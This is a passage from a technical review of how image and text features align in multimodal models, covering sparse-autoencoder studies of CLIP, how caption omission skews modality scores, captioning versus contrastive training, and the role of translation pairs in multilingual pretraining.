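Adding the term raised the ratio in every model, and shared features then accounted for more of the alignment than single-modality features did. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features account for all of it, but the results only partly support this. When single-modality features were removed, five of the six models lost less than two percentage points on LAION, but all six lost between three and ten on MSCOCO.

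The added term also made little difference to the effect of most removals. With ordinary autoencoders, removing the single-modality features lowered retrieval accuracy by 22 points for the smaller CLIP model on LAION, but by no more than four for any of the others. These retrieval figures are also for rebuilt embeddings, which have already lost information. On MSCOCO, retrieval found the right partner 71% of the time with CLIP's original embeddings and 53% with the rebuilt ones.

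Shared features were also useful for editing. In the FashionIQ test, a model is given a picture of a garment and a description of how a similar garment differs from it, and has to find a picture of the second garment. Using only the shared features of the description improved retrieval in all six models, though by less than two points in each.

The removals nearly closed the modality gap. In CLIP's LAION embeddings, the distance between the average image and the average text fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The most energetic single-modality features were near copies of each other. Those for text had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, and no two were ever active together, so they act like one constant that marks an embedding as text. This may explain why weighting by activity made Papadimitriou and colleagues' features look even more separate. An autoencoder that rebuilds embeddings from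 features alone needs some very active ones to supply the offset between images and texts.

### One concept with two directions

An autoencoder can merge an image feature and a text feature without losing anything only if both have the same direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested whether they do. In their model, an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $y$ of its caption are sums over the same concepts:

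$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

The activation $z_i$ of concept $i$ is the same for an image and its caption, but the concept's image direction $\phi_i$ and text direction $\psi_i$ may differ. Both directions have length one.

To estimate the directions, Lee and colleagues trained one autoencoder on images alone and another on texts alone, so that neither could influence the other. They then used 65 object categories from MSCOCO, each with at least 50 photographs showing the object and 50 captions mentioning it. For each category, they picked the image feature that best separated photographs with the object from those without it, and the text feature that best separated captions that mention it from those that do not. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two directions averaged 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61°. The directions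 are far from identical but closer than chance would predict. Two random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the smaller CLIP model's embeddings, would usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, compared with the average of 0.489 found here.

Lee and colleagues also paired features by how closely their activations rise and fall together on matching images and captions. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Across four models, features with higher correlations tended to be closer, but most of those with correlations of at least 0.8 were still some distance apart.

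Some of this distance could be noise, because even two autoencoders trained on the same data learn slightly different directions. To measure the noise, the researchers trained two autoencoders on images and two on texts, with different random starting values, and compared features with correlations of at least 0.6.

| Features compared | Average distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.168 | 34° |
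| Text and text | 0.170 | 34° |
| Image and text | 0.560 | 64° |
| Image and text, only the 5% most reproducible features | 0.27 | 43° |

The distance between modalities is more than three times the distance within each one. Counting only the most reproducible features halves the distance between modalities, so unreliable features inflate the overall figure, but a difference between modalities remains.

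#### How reconstruction splits a concept

A difference in direction is enough to make an ordinary autoencoder split a concept. Take a single concept whose image direction $\phi$ and text direction $\psi$ have cosine $\rho$. If the dictionary contains both directions, it rebuilds both embeddings perfectly. If it has only one entry for the concept, the best choice lies halfway between them, in the direction of $\phi + \psi$. The part of each embedding that this entry cannot rebuild is

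$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of its squared length. At the average cosine of 0.489, this is about 26%.

The limit on active features does not penalize having separate image and caption features for the same concept, because each embedding needs just one active feature either way. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary will therefore use two entries for the concept, with modality scores of 1 and 0. Lee and colleagues prove this for any number of concepts, provided that very few are active at once and the dictionary has at least twice as many entries as there are concepts. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, but it merges the ones that are similar, which may belong to different concepts.

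A reward for similar codes can outweigh the loss from merging. In a simplified version of Dhimoïla and colleagues' method with one concept, merging becomes worthwhile when the weight of the reward exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

The threshold is about 0.69 for a cosine of 0.489 and about 0.11 for a cosine of 0.9. The merged feature points halfway between the two original directions, so a feature that looks shared may be an average of two that are only partly aligned. The simplified version does not scale the codes to length one, so these thresholds cannot be compared with the weight of 0.0001 that Dhimoïla and colleagues used.

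Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the two dictionaries separate and match their features afterwards, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested the matched dictionaries by using the sparse codes, instead of CLIP's embeddings, to retrieve MSCOCO captions for photographs. The matched dictionaries ranked a correct caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary joint autoencoder and 4.7% for one with the reward for similar codes. The matching also agreed with the features picked separately for the object categories in 29 of 65 cases, compared with 16 and 18 for the two joint autoencoders.

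More than half the categories are still unmatched. Rotating one set of codes onto the other, which lets features mix, raised retrieval from 18.7% to 25.5% in a comparison with one run per method. This suggests image and text features often do not correspond one to one, as with the surfboards.

### The model or the measuring tool

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the autoencoders. Dhimoïla and colleagues calculated the alignment ratio for the same CLIP model with five ordinary types of autoencoder and two dictionary sizes, and it ranged from 0.33 to 2.71. At 0.33, single-modality features carry about three quarters of the alignment, while at 2.71, shared features do. The highest value came from the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, with a large dictionary and about 50 active features per embedding. It was slightly higher than the 2.69 for the autoencoder with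 the added term at that size.

The choice of threshold adds to the disagreement. A feature with a score of 0.92 appears near the image end of Papadimitriou and colleagues' histograms, but Dhimoïla and colleagues count it as shared.

A different kind of change to the autoencoder can also improve how well the two modalities match. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, so their results do not bear directly on CLIP's embeddings. A feature that should respond to a park bench may also respond to patches of the grass around it. To prevent this, they divided each image into regions of neighbouring patches that the model relates to one another, and penalised features that were active in several regions. Although they applied the penalty only to images, the agreement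 between what features respond to in images and in text rose by 3.08% on average. The gain is small, and a language model judged the agreement, but they changed only the autoencoder.

Lee and colleagues' distances are harder to attribute to the method, because each modality has its own autoencoder, so images and texts do not compete. But the best image feature for forks may really be a feature for tables laid for a meal, in which case part of the distance reflects a difference between concepts. Each image direction may also contain a little of the offset that all images share. Comparing two image autoencoders would not reveal this offset, because both would include it. The autoencoders' constant terms should absorb most of it, and subtracting each modality's average embedding before training would be a simple check.

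The studies can be partly reconciled. With the added term, Dhimoïla and colleagues' autoencoders explained at most 2.2 percentage points less of the variance. Merging many pairs of directions 61° apart would probably have caused a larger loss, unless other active features made up for it. The term may mostly have merged directions that were already close and left very different ones separate. On present evidence, whether a feature is active in only one modality is a poor guide to how a model represents a concept, but some difference between image and text directions probably exists in the models themselves.

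### Sky in photographs and sky in captions

Selective captions also distort these measures. This is an inference from the measures' definitions, and none of the studies estimates the size of the effect.

Suppose a model has one direction for sky, which is exactly the same for images and texts and equally active whenever sky is present in a photograph or mentioned in a caption. Sky appears in 60% of the photographs, but only 5% of the captions mention it. The modality score is then

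$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.05} \approx 0.92.$$

The feature for sky is fully shared between images and captions. It looks specific to images only because some captions don't mention the sky.

If captions mention a visible thing with probability $m$ and never mention it when it is absent, a shared feature for that thing has a score of $1/(1+m)$, however common the thing is in photographs. Berger and Ponti's mention rates give an idea of the scores to expect from ordinary captions.

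| Content | Share of captions that mention it when visible | Modality score of a perfectly shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 0.59 |
| People | 66% | 0.60 |
| Bags | 11% | 0.90 |
| Sky in the example | 8% | 0.92 |
| Jewellery | 7% | 0.93 |

The same calculation gives 0.5 for a shared feature when the pair is a sentence and its faithful translation. A German translation mentions the sky if and only if the English sentence does, so the feature is equally active in both languages. Details that only one language requires would cause exceptions. A score near 0 or 1 for ordinary content would therefore suggest separate features, whereas with captions it may only mean that people seldom mention that content when they describe an image.

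The equal-energy assumption fails for the same reason. Sky has twelve times as much energy in the images as in the captions, and the two would be equal only if each mention activated the feature about 3.5 times as strongly as each photograph. The added term in the loss has a related problem. When a caption omits the sky, correctly activating the sky feature for the image makes the two codes less alike. Dhimoïla and colleagues' wide band for shared features gives some protection, since under these assumptions a shared feature falls outside it only if captions mention the thing less than about one time in nineteen.

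Assuming equal strength is a simplification, because image encoders have an object bias. If photographs activated the sky direction only a twelfth as strongly as captions that mention it, the average activations would be equal and Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality score would be 0.5. A score calculated from energy would be 0.08, which suggests a text feature. An autoencoder might also set such weak image activations to zero, which would make the feature look entirely textual, even though the direction is the same in all these cases.

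Omission also affects the two other tests. If captions mention sky only when it is visible, the correlation between the image and text activations in the original example is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.60\times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.60\times0.40\times0.05\times0.95}} \approx 0.19.$$

This correlation is far below the cut-off of 0.6 in Lee and colleagues' comparison of training runs. An animal that appears in 1% of photographs and is mentioned in 69% of their captions would have a correlation of 0.83 and pass. Comparisons that rely on correlation therefore mostly cover things that captions usually mention. The sky direction would also predict modality surprisingly well, even though it has nothing to do with modality. Guessing "image" when the feature is active and "text" otherwise would be right for 60% of images and 95% of texts, or 77.5% overall if there are equally many of both.

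Lee and colleagues' model gives an image and its caption the same activations, so captions in it cannot omit anything. From this, they prove that if matching embeddings point in different directions, at least one concept must have different image and text directions. The conclusion does not hold when captions omit attributes. In the scene with ten attributes, images and captions use the same directions, but the cosine between their embeddings is only 0.55 because each caption includes only three attributes. A gap between matching embeddings is therefore evidence of partly aligned features only if the captions are complete.

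### Measuring direction apart from frequency

Lee and colleagues' comparison of 65 object categories avoids this confound, although their proof does not. They chose each image feature by what the photographs show and each text feature by what the captions mention, so a caption that omits a visible fork counts as a text without a fork. The distance between the two directions does not depend on how often either feature is active. The figure of 0.511 is therefore the best available evidence that partly aligned features are common, though the doubts about matching and offsets still apply. It covers only MSCOCO's object categories, which do not include backgrounds such as sky.

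Liao and colleagues collect the image regions and text that most strongly activate a feature and compare what the two sets mean, so a feature can pass this test even if captions rarely activate it. The approach depends on how well a language model summarises the examples, and looking only at the strongest examples may miss weaker activations that mean something else.

Removing features and measuring retrieval gives direct evidence about what the features do, but only for content that captions mention. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe image-only features that respond to electronic devices and sports, which captions can easily describe, and one that responds to badly cropped pictures, which few captions would mention. Removing a feature for something that captions usually omit would barely affect retrieval, so a small loss does not show that the feature is meaningless or that text could not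 use the same direction.

Researchers could remove most of the confound by calculating the modality score only from pairs in which the photograph shows an object and the caption mentions it. A shared sky feature would then score 0.5 if it were equally active for the photograph and the caption, while separate image and text features would still score 1 and 0. MSCOCO's annotations already make this possible for its object categories, but none of these studies reports such a score. The autoencoder's threshold could still turn a small difference in strength into a large one, so researchers would also need to consider the distance between directions.

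As a control, one could train the same type of autoencoder on a multilingual encoder's embeddings of English captions and their German translations. If most features for ordinary content still responded to only one language, the cause would have to be the autoencoder or the encoder rather than omission. If most scored about 0.5, that would show that the autoencoder can find shared features when the pairs are complete.

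Omission may make the directions themselves differ, as well as hiding features that are shared. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns the image and text directions of a concept more strongly the more often the concept is active. When captions are selective, alignment should depend on how often the concept is active in both the image and its caption. For sky, this happens in 5% of pairs, compared with 60% if every caption mentioned visible sky, so only a twelfth as many pairs would help align its directions. If this is right, the two directions should be farther apart for objects that captions usually omit than for those they nearly always mention. The annotations for the 65 categories could be used to test this, since they record both what each photograph shows and what its captions mention, but Lee and colleagues report only the average distance.

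## How learning to write captions differs from learning to match them

Most multimodal language models, the systems that answer questions about pictures, learn from caption pairs by writing the captions. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns each patch of a photograph into a vector $v_i$. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors $p_i$ of the same length as the language model's own word vectors. The language model receives them ahead of the text and predicts the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a photograph $x$ and caption tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give it, is

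$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Nothing in this loss compares an image vector with a caption vector.

### How the gradient reaches the image

In the models that Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained, the image positions have no loss of their own. The image side can therefore learn only through the caption's tokens, whose attention layers draw on the image positions. With a linear projector, $p_i = Wv_i$, the gradient is

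$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_i \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i}\,v_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i} = -\sum_t\frac{\partial \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{\partial p_i}.$$

If engineers freeze the language model, the gradient still passes through its layers to the projector but doesn't change them. If they leave the image encoder trainable, the gradient continues into it. When Brown and colleagues froze a contrastively trained encoder instead, the model's average on 16 visual question-answering tests fell from 47.5% to 45.5%, and its score on reading text and charts fell from 40.3% to 36.6%.

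Some words in a caption train the image encoder more than others. After "Brick layers constructing a", a language model can guess "wall" with little help from the photograph. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* that the first words of a caption therefore train the encoder most. In a variant called CapPa, they made the model predict all the words at once from the image alone in 75% of training examples. With ten labelled images per class, the resulting encoder classified 59.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57.2% after ordinary captioning.

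### Two captions under both losses

Let $f(X)$ be what the image vectors retain of a photograph $X$ with caption $Y$. The lowest average loss that any language model could reach with them is

$$H(Y\mid f(X)) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y\mid f(X)).$$

$H(Y\mid X)$ comes from the captioner's choice of content and wording, and no encoder can reduce it. The second term is the information about the caption that the encoder discards. It is zero if the image vectors keep everything that affects how likely each caption is. The model can spread its probability over many valid captions, so the image vectors can hold the men's trade, the scaffolding and the colour of the brick, even if no caption mentions all three.

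Suppose a photograph of bricklayers on scaffolding comes with "Bricklayers at work" half the time and "Men on scaffolding" the other half. A second photograph, equally common, is identical except that the men stand on the ground. Its captions are "Bricklayers at work" and "Men on the ground".

If the encoder keeps information about the scaffolding, the language model can give each of the first photograph's captions a probability of 1/2, for a loss of one bit. If the encoder discards that information, the two photographs get the same vectors. The best prediction is then 1/2 for "Bricklayers at work" and 1/4 for each of the others, and the average loss rises to 1.5 bits.

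In contrastive training, the loss depends on the rest of the batch. The table shows the half of the loss for matching each caption to a photograph. It assumes that the batch contains one other photograph and that training can make the probabilities as sharp as necessary.

| Task for the first photograph's captions | Loss if the encoder keeps the scaffolding | Loss if it drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the caption | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
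| Match it, when the other photograph shows a zebra | 0 | 0 |
| Match it, when the other photograph is the near-identical one | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

Encoding the scaffolding always lowers the captioning loss by half a bit, but it lowers the matching loss only if the batch contains a photograph that the scaffolding helps to rule out. Large batches are more likely to contain such a photograph, so the difference is one of degree. In the scene with ten attributes, dropping one attribute raises the captioning loss by 0.3 bits, the same as the earlier estimate for matching.

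The losses also constrain the vectors differently. If the two captions have vectors at right angles, the best image vector for matching lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Captioning has no target for that cosine, and any image vector works if the language model can predict from it that both captions are likely.

Like matching, captioning does not reward a model for representing a property that captions never mention, such as the number of bricks in a wall, unless that property helps predict something captions do mention.

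### Comparisons of trained models

Tschannen and colleagues trained captioning and contrastive models on the same billion web images with alt-text, using about the same computing power. They tested both on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a true caption and a slightly altered one. When the alteration swapped two objects or attributes, the captioning model was right 84.0% of the time and the contrastive model 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. This gap is expected from the two training losses. A batch seldom contains a photograph whose caption has the same words in a different order, so a contrastive model can match images to captions while ignoring word order, but a captioning model has to predict each word in its place.

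Part of that advantage may come from knowledge of language, because the captioning model scores a sentence with its text decoder, which has learned what captions usually look like. When Brown and colleagues gave their own models an unrelated image, the models still scored the true caption higher in about 65% of SugarCrepe's swap and replacement items, compared with about 79% with the right image. Tschannen and colleagues, however, regarded SugarCrepe as safe from this problem.

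Tests of the encoder alone show smaller differences. With a new decoder on top of each frozen encoder, CapPa reached 68.3% on general questions about photographs and the contrastive encoder 66.7%. On questions that require reading text in the image, the scores were 62.2% and 56.5%. On ImageNet classification, the two encoders scored almost the same.

The encoder's original training matters even less if the encoder is then trained further with a language model. Brown and colleagues built every component from scratch and gave each method the same total compute. Whether or not they had first trained the encoder separately, they then trained it together with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the captioning loss.

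| Earlier training of the encoder | Average on visual questions | SugarCrepe, swaps and replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 78.9% |
| Matching images with text | 47.5% | 78.8% |
| Captioning | 48.3% | 78.4% |
| Images without text | 49.3% | 79.9% |

With a larger language model, the encoder without earlier training did best on visual questions, scoring 51.2% compared with 46.5% to 48.1% for the others.

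Some developers combine the two losses. SigLIP2, for example, trains with captioning as well as matching, according to *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* (2025). *OpenVision* (2025) reports that removing the caption decoder from a combined system lowered its scores on most multimodal tests, while *OpenVision 2* (2025) removes the matching loss instead. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) finds that on chest X-rays, captioning beats matching on most tasks when both work with whole images, but that the better method depends on the spatial scale.

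### Mapping images into features that already exist

A language model trained on text already has features for much of what photographs show, such as scaffolding. If the model stays frozen, caption pairs can only teach the projector to turn pictures of scaffolding into vectors that activate the feature the model learned from text, so the pairs cannot create the shared feature themselves.

This probably demands less of the captions. A linear projector applies one matrix to every concept, so

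$$W(\alpha v_1+\beta v_2) = \alpha Wv_1+\beta Wv_2.$$

If captions determine where $v_1$ and $v_2$ go, they also determine where every combination of the two goes, including combinations that represent something no caption mentions. The loss does not measure whether those combinations end up in the right place. This is an inference from the mathematics, but it fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that switching to a linear projector or to much shorter captions made no substantial difference to how often image vectors resembled fitting words.

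In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to connect a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, to a frozen language model, Vicuna, using only caption pairs. DINOv2 had learned from images alone. On CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, a rotation reached 0.35, a learned linear map 0.29 and a two-layer network 0.47. A rotation preserves every angle between image vectors, so its result suggests that the two models had arranged their concepts in partly similar ways before anyone connected them. The better result for the two-layer network shows that the arrangements were far from identical.

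A decoder already trained on text does not necessarily help an image encoder learn. When Tschannen and colleagues trained an encoder with a mostly frozen, pretrained text decoder, the encoder reached 42.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% when the decoder learned from scratch alongside it. When they also let the pretrained decoder change during training, the encoder reached 48.6%.

### Where image inputs meet language features

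In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues looked for the layer at which image vectors begin to use features learned from text. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 language model with a linear projector, which they trained on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. Sparse autoencoders trained on the language model's text activations already existed for every layer, and they still described its features correctly because the language model had not changed.

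In the early layers, the text dictionaries reconstructed the image vectors poorly and needed unusually many features. Both problems eased in the middle and later layers, levelling off around layer 18 of 26. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the description of any of the three most active features matched something in the picture. Matches became common at about the same depth.

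*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) is consistent with this. It adapts a text model's autoencoders to its multimodal version. Autoencoders trained on text tokens stay close to the original dictionary, while those trained on image tokens change more in the early layers.

Krojer and colleagues suggest that earlier methods compared image vectors with the wrong word vectors. They stored a language model's vectors for words in three million short descriptions, at several layers, and searched for the ones nearest to each image vector. The nearest word vectors could come from a different layer than the image vector. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the image. Across 15 models, it found a fitting word for 68% of image vectors, compared with 32% when the candidates were the model's input word vectors and 24% with the logit lens, which reads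 off the word an intermediate vector would produce at the output.

Image vectors entering the language model were often closest to text vectors from layers 8 to 16. This could explain some of the delay that Venhoff and colleagues found, because a dictionary of layer 2's text features will fit an image vector badly if that vector resembles text from layer 10. It probably does not explain the whole delay, since their fit did not level off until layer 18 of a fairly shallow model.

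The 68% is also generous, because a vector counted as interpretable if just one of five words fit, even if that word described a different part of the image. In three ready-made models, a few text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Correcting for this raised the share of interpretable vectors in those models to between 50% and 80%.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested alignment by constructing images. They took Gemma 3's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until its vector pointed in a similar direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had no part in making the picture, what it showed. GPT-5 recognised more than half the animals and 70% of the seasons in pictures made with layer 1 vectors.

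These figures depend on a hint about the category, and because there are only four seasons, guessing the season would be right about a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some pictures contained the written word instead of the thing itself. Famous people and nationalities failed at every layer, but this does not show that alignment is absent, because the search for a picture may have failed. The method does show that some concepts have related image and text directions long before layer 18, at least in a model whose language layers had also trained on images.

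Vectors can point in similar directions without that similarity affecting a model's output. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does in Chameleon, another multimodal model, with pictures of two colours. They replaced the internal vectors for one colour with a vector built from the word for a third, then asked the model which colours the picture contained. Changing only one of the two colours guarded against a simpler explanation, that the insertion just made the model more likely to repeat the new colour word. They report that such interventions reliably changed the output as intended. This is stronger evidence for a shared code than similarity alone, but it concerns only a very simple property.

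Other work separates shared and private features by design. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues divided a dictionary of features for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3 into image-only, text-only and shared parts. In their examples, image-only features respond to things missing from the paired text, often in the background. Because the researchers imposed this division, it doesn't measure how many features images and text share in these models. Their training also rewards shared features for rising and falling together in an image and its text. Captions rarely mention sky, so a sky feature that both modalities could use may end up in the image-only part. The same distortion affects studies of CLIP-like models.

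### Questions about what captions leave out

A question can be about a detail that a caption omits. "Are the men standing on scaffolding?" has a definite answer, and a model trained on it with the captioning loss must find that answer in the photograph. Much of the uncertainty in a caption comes from the choice of what to describe, and a question settles almost all of that choice. An image with a question resembles a sentence to be translated in this respect, although a one-word answer conveys very little of the image.

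In the scene with ten attributes, an encoder that drops the scaffolding loses 0.3 bits per caption but one bit on every question about scaffolding. Ten different questions cover the whole scene, while independent captions partly repeat each other. Questions can also be about absent things, which captioners seldom mention.

People still choose the questions, and training does not reward a model for representing a property that appears in no question or caption. A question also helps little if its answer is easy to guess without the image. For an image $X$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, the image can contribute only $I(X;A\mid Q)$ of information about the answer, which is small for "What colour is the banana?" if nearly every banana in the data is yellow. Low resolution can also remove details before an image reaches the model. Brown and colleagues doubled the width and height of their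 images for training on questions, because reading text and charts requires fine detail.

Shen and colleagues' systems, trained on captions alone without such data, correctly answered between 17% and 36% of COCO-QA's questions about objects, numbers, colours and locations. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, they scored between 57% and 83%. Low scores could mean that the image vectors lack the answers, or that a model trained only to write captions may be unable to use the information in them to answer questions. One could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without questions about a chosen property, then testing whether a simple classifier can recover that property from the image vectors.

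### Translation under the same loss

A translation model can use the same loss, with a source sentence $S$ in place of the photograph and a translation $T$ in place of the caption. The lowest possible loss, $H(T\mid S)$, mostly reflects the choice of wording. If the source's statement about scaffolding carries one bit of information, a representation that drops it raises the translation model's loss by the full bit every time, because the translation has to repeat the statement. The corresponding increase for the captioner in the ten-attribute scene is 0.3 bits. The same training method therefore gives a stronger and steadier reward for keeping each fact when the pairs are translations.

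Wu and colleagues come close to comparing translations and captions directly by applying the same test to both. They measured how much more similar a model's vectors are for matching items than for mismatched ones, using 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs and 1,000 MSCOCO images with captions. Matching items had more similar vectors in both cases, and for translations the effect was strongest in the middle layers. None of the models had been trained with a loss that rewards similarity. But they used text models for the translations and multimodal models for the captions, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable.

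In ordinary next-token training, a multilingual model predicts German text as well as English text, so it can learn German features from German sentences that have no translation. In the captioning models described above, the loss covers only the text, so unless the image encoder was also trained separately on images, everything it learns has to come from the accompanying words.

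## How much translations contribute to shared features across languages

Translation pairs make up a tiny part of a multilingual language model's training data. Most German sentences in that data have no English counterpart, yet the model develops features that respond to the same meaning in both languages. If the few translations cause this sharing, caption pairs might do the same for images, but only for what the captions describe. If the sharing has another cause, that cause may be absent for images.

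### Training without bilingual pages

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data with the translations removed. They collected web pages in English, German, Spanish and French, with 60 billion tokens per language, and looked for pages that combine English with one of the others. A fast program flagged 5% of the collection as possibly bilingual, and a large language model confirmed about 2%.

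Of the confirmed pages, 14% were parallel, such as a flat listing or a thesis abstract in two languages. Another 72% were code-switched, meaning they mixed languages without providing translations, as when an English article quotes a foreign song. The rest had unrelated text in a second language, such as a French notice about Flash Player on an English page. Parallel pages made up only about 0.3% of the collection.

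Shao and colleagues trained four 1.35-billion-parameter models for each pairing of English with another language. The table gives the average BLEU over six translation directions and the percentage of exactly correct answers on two question-answering tests, averaged over German and Spanish. In XQuAD, the model reads a passage in one language and answers in the other. In MLQA, only the question is in the other language.

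| Training pages | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No bilingual pages | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| No bilingual pages except parallel ones | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| No bilingual pages except code-switched ones | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Parallel pages alone brought the translation score back to 91% of its original value. Code-switched pages helped far less, even though there are five times as many of them. They nearly doubled the score for Spanish-to-English translation but did not improve English-to-German translation.

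Part of the drop in BLEU came from outputs in the wrong language rather than errors in meaning. When Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to translate English into German, the model trained without bilingual pages produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Most of its other outputs were in English. Its German outputs still scored only 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the other model's. Its German translations tended to preserve who did what but lose details. One dropped the word "immediately", and another translated a man's "kids" as his family.

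Individual scores on tests of inference, common sense and factual knowledge rose or fell by up to about five points, with no consistent pattern. These results are weak evidence about shared features because most of the tests use one language at a time. A model trained on 60 billion tokens of German could answer German questions with features it uses only for German.

The models' internal vectors are more informative. Shao and colleagues took 3,000 sentences and 2,000 words with known translations and checked how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the right translation. At layer 12 of 24, it did for 93.7% of sentences in the model trained on everything and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual pages. Word matches fell more, from 68.7% to 55.1% at layer 12 and from 40.7% to 19.7% at layer 6. Translations therefore seem to improve the match between individual words,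 while most of the match between sentences develops without them.

The filter worked page by page, so an English news story and its German version at a different URL could both have stayed in the training data. The four languages also share an alphabet and many related words, so the result may not hold for English and Chinese.

### Translations side by side and translations apart

A model probably learns little about translating when a text and its translation are on separate pages. Qorib, Li and Ng (*Just Go Parallel*, 2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text and replaced a small part of it with sentences from 88 million English-Indonesian and English-Chinese translation pairs. The table gives BLEU scores for prompts with five example translations.

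| Text added throughout training | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the Indonesian and Chinese sentences | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| All sentences, with translations apart | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| All sentences, each next to its translation | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |

The last two models trained on the same sentences for the same amount of time, so the difference between them comes from where the translations were placed. When a sentence directly follows its translation, the model can use one to predict the other, which lowers the training loss, but it cannot do this when the two are far apart.

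Translation pairs helped most when they came at the end of training. When they came at the start, the model lost the ability to translate once the pairs ran out.

However, BLEU is an unreliable measure of shared features. Qorib and colleagues also trained models on translation pairs in a single direction at the end of training. When prompted without examples, the model trained to translate from English into Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction but 0.07 in reverse, compared with 1.5 in reverse for a model trained without any added pairs. A shared representation of meaning should help in both directions, so this failure suggests that much of what the model learned from the pairs was how to respond to requests in one direction, and that a model can have shared features and still translate badly.

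Qorib and colleagues found benefits beyond translation. Placing translated sentences next to each other led to better common-sense reasoning in Indonesian than keeping them apart, but made little difference in Chinese. The Indonesian gain seems to conflict with the stable scores in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A likely explanation is that Shao and colleagues' models had 60 billion tokens of ordinary text in each language, while Qorib and colleagues' had only about 1.5 billion in Indonesian, so linking it to English helped more. Qorib and colleagues ran each setting only once, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

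A model that has learned many languages can improve in another largely without translation pairs. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa–English pairs or unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa. Llama-3.1-8B's BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.9 with pairs and to 24.8 without them. The smaller TinyAya-3B's score rose from 23.5 to 27.8 with pairs and to 26.6 without them.

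They also found that a model's score for translating from a source language $S$ into a target language $T$ was close to a sum of separate contributions:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ depends only on the source and $\beta_T$ only on the target. In Llama, the sum of these terms accounted for 93% of the variation. This is expected if the model maps every language into a common representation and generates every language from it, because a separate mechanism for each language pair would make some combinations much better or worse than the sum predicts. Brinton and colleagues caution that the original training may still have needed translation pairs to create such a representation.

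### Sharing without pairs

Features inside multilingual models follow a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to one layer's feed-forward network and uses a few active features to predict the output of that network and of those in later layers. For each feature $f$, the researchers worked out what share $p_l(f)$ of the text sequences that activate it is in language $l$. They then calculated the entropy of these shares, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1:

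$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f).$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. In models with 12 layers, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese also had this pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so the shared features do not depend on English.

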